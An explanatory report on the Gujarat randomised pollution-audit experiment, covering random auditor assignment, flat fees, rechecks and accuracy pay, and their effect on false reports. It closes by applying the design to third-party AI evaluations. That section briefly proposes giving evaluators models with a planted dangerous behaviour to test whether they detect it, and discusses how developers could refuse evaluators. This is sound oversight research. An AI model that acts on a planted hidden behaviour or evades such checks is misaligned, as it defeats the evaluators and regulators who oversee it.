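In 1995, farmers sued the state for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the experiment's funders. The Gujarat High Court then ordered yearly audits of heavily polluting plants. An auditor had to visit each plant three times a year, sample its wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

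The court's safeguards limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and let the regulator withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed false reports. But a plant that disliked its auditor could still hire another one.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as ₹10,000 to ₹15,000 (about $200 to $300 at the time). Plants that reported a payment under the old rules paid ₹24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly ₹40,000. At the prices plants were paying, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. A plant that only wants a passing report has no reason to pay for laboratory work, so competition pushed the price towards the cost of writing a report without measuring anything.

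### The new rules

The experiment covered small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, in Gujarat, during the 2009 and 2010 audit years. The new rules applied to 233 plants, and the other 240 kept the old ones.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants, and the plant had to use that auditor. More certified auditors volunteered for this work than the researchers needed.

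A central pool paid the auditors a flat ₹45,000 per audit. The researchers based the fee on the regulator's charges for sampling, plus a small margin. They also raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether polluters would pay into one.

Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew about the rechecks, but in the first year nobody had specified a penalty for failing one.

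In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks.

The first-year fee was a plain fixed price, except that the rechecks could expose an auditor who cut corners.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This allowed a direct comparison of accuracy under the two systems. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 of the 473 plants.

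### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 73% of plants emitted dust at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, a range that looked plausible and avoided trouble. The rechecks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit, compared with 7% above the limit in the auditors' reports.

The next table covers all the pollutants. It combines the study's estimates of how often readings were within the legal limit.

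| Readings within the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to rechecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false passes, but auditors still reported more than twice as many dust readings just below the limit as the rechecks found.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass at plants under the new rules, where someone other than the plant hired and checked the firm. Because the same firms, with the same staff and equipment, reported differently under the two sets of rules, the result can't be explained by honest firms volunteering for the new system while dishonest ones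 stayed away.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Their average readings in the final survey were 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that ran the project, reports an overall fall of 28%. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

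The share of plants within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This fits how the regulator behaved, since only the worst polluters faced a high risk of severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

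The pollution result is less certain than the result on false reports. Part of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, since the plants had long records of violations. They also estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

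### Which change did the work

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The sample was too small to test each change alone. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone, and a rough calculation of an auditor's profit supports their doubt.

They estimate that an auditor who starts taking real measurements spends about ₹26,000 more per plant. If a proper audit costs ₹40,000, one without measurements costs about ₹14,000. The last row of the table assumes that the honest auditor gets the top fee in the second year and the dishonest one gets the bottom fee.

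| Fee | Profit with real measurements | Profit without them |
|---|---|---|
| Old average price (₹24,000) | −₹16,000 | ₹10,000 |
| New flat fee (₹45,000) | ₹5,000 | ₹31,000 |
| Second-year fee (₹52,500 or ₹35,000) | ₹12,500 | ₹21,000 |

The higher fee covered the cost of an honest audit, but skipping the measurements would still have earned an auditor more that year, even with the accuracy bonus. The risk of losing future work after a failed recheck probably deterred cheating. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have an 89% chance of at least one recheck.

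Random assignment matters because, if plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have kept bringing in customers, whatever the rechecks found.

### Pay for accuracy

For each pollutant, the second-year scheme subtracted the recheck from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the rechecks. It averaged the results separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged those two figures. The most accurate half of the auditors got ₹52,500 per audit, the next quarter got ₹40,000 and the least accurate quarter got ₹35,000. The average fee stayed at ₹45,000, so the bonus cost nothing extra.

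Because the score averages the gaps, an auditor who reports one pollutant too high and another too low by the same amount gets a perfect score.

When the bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants and to the earlier trend. This is decent evidence that the bonus improved reporting, but it isn't experimental, because all the auditors under the new rules got the bonus at the same time. Anything else that changed for that group in early 2010 could also have caused the jump.

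The first year's results also make the jump harder to interpret. Reports under the new rules started about 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others, but on the fitted trend that gap had nearly closed by the end of 2009. Duflo and colleagues attribute the decline to plants reducing their pollution. Some auditors may also have gone back to underreporting once they noticed that failing a recheck had no stated consequence. If so, the bonus restored the effect of a reform that was weakening. The colleges didn't recheck plants audited under the old rules that year, so the two groups' accuracy can't be compared at that point.

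The bonus doesn't seem to have led auditors to exaggerate. In the last season of the second year, their readings were still about 0.09 standard deviations below the rechecks.

### What Gujarat and others kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but a court had ordered the audits and did not agree to the changes until 2015. Since then, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee.

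Gujarat didn't adopt the on-site rechecks, which had made cheating risky. As of 2019, officials were reading the reports themselves, and a former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie's list of the changes doesn't include an accuracy bonus either. Gujarat therefore runs a version that the experiment never tested.

A later review by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), was not encouraging. CAG examined reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. According to its *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution, some of the air readings in those reports didn't match the regulator's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The reports weren't public, and most omitted the total amount of pollution emitted. The 26 units included power stations and refineries, which are much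 larger than the plants in the experiment, so the review isn't a direct test of the reform. CAG also reported that the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts in 2018, which may help explain why nobody was doing rechecks.

Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of the scheme but kept their existing rules, under which plants certify themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency cited the study in guidance on independent verification. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

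The researchers' later work relied less on auditors. Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, with Anant Sudarshan, tested a market in pollution permits in Surat, where 344 factories had sensors that sent live readings to the regulator. Half of the factories, chosen at random, joined the market and cut their emissions by 20 to 30% relative to the rest, according to J-PAL. In Maharashtra, the same team is studying public star ratings for plants. Pilot results suggest a rated plant is more likely to receive a legal notice from the regulator.

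### Copying it for AI evaluation

Random assignment needs a pool of evaluators who could each do the job. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms doing nearly identical work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, and most such organisations specialise in one kind of risk. Picking at random between two or three biology evaluators would add little randomness, but it would still stop the developer from choosing its own evaluator. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and AI evaluators probably need longer assignments too.

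The rechecks need a true value to compare with, such as the dust level in a chimney. Part of an evaluator's work can be checked in the same way, since a second team can rerun the same test and see whether it gets similar results. For the €600,000 evaluation in the section on the AI Office, repeating a fifth of the runs would cost about €20,000 in tokens. The developer would have to keep the tested version available. Brundage and colleagues mention a tool, stampr-AI, that detects when the model behind a service has changed.

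However, rerunning a test can't show whether it was a good one, because both teams may miss an ability that a better scaffold would have revealed. One remedy follows an idea from the economist David Rahman, cited by Duflo and colleagues, in which the payer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could occasionally give evaluators a model with a planted dangerous behaviour and count how many find it.

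Honest evaluators will also disagree by chance. If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts and two teams each make 100 attempts, there is a 46% chance that only one of them sees a success. Paying for accuracy based on one such comparison would mostly reward luck. The Gujarat score averaged many readings, and an AI version would need to do the same.

At Gujarat's 20% recheck rate, an evaluator with four contracts a year would have a 59% chance of at least one recheck. Matching the 89% chance for an auditor with ten visits would require rechecking about 42% of contracts.

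The fee for AI evaluations is also harder to set. Gujarat's regulator already had prices for each laboratory test, and plants were similar enough for one flat fee. A pool for AI evaluations would probably need a mixed contract like those discussed for the AI Office.

Access may be the largest obstacle to assigning AI evaluators at random. A Gujarat plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, and the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. Even so, roughly three in ten plants filed nothing in a given year, and the most polluting plants seem to have been less likely to file. An AI developer with no legal duty to give access could refuse an assigned evaluator it disliked, so random assignment would probably miss the developers that most need testing.

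Someone also has to act on the reports. The plants that reduced their pollution were the ones that expected punishment. Similarly, a developer would have little reason to change its model in response to an accurate evaluation that no regulator or customer uses.

A trial with AI evaluators could be fairly small if the effect were as large as in Gujarat. Detecting a fall in false reports from 29% to 5% would take about 35 evaluations under each set of rules, while detecting a fall to 15% would take about 134. Even 35 is a lot when METR has published 15 reports on particular models since 2023. A trial could instead randomise individual tests within each evaluation, with the same evaluators working under both sets of rules, as some of Gujarat's audit firms did.
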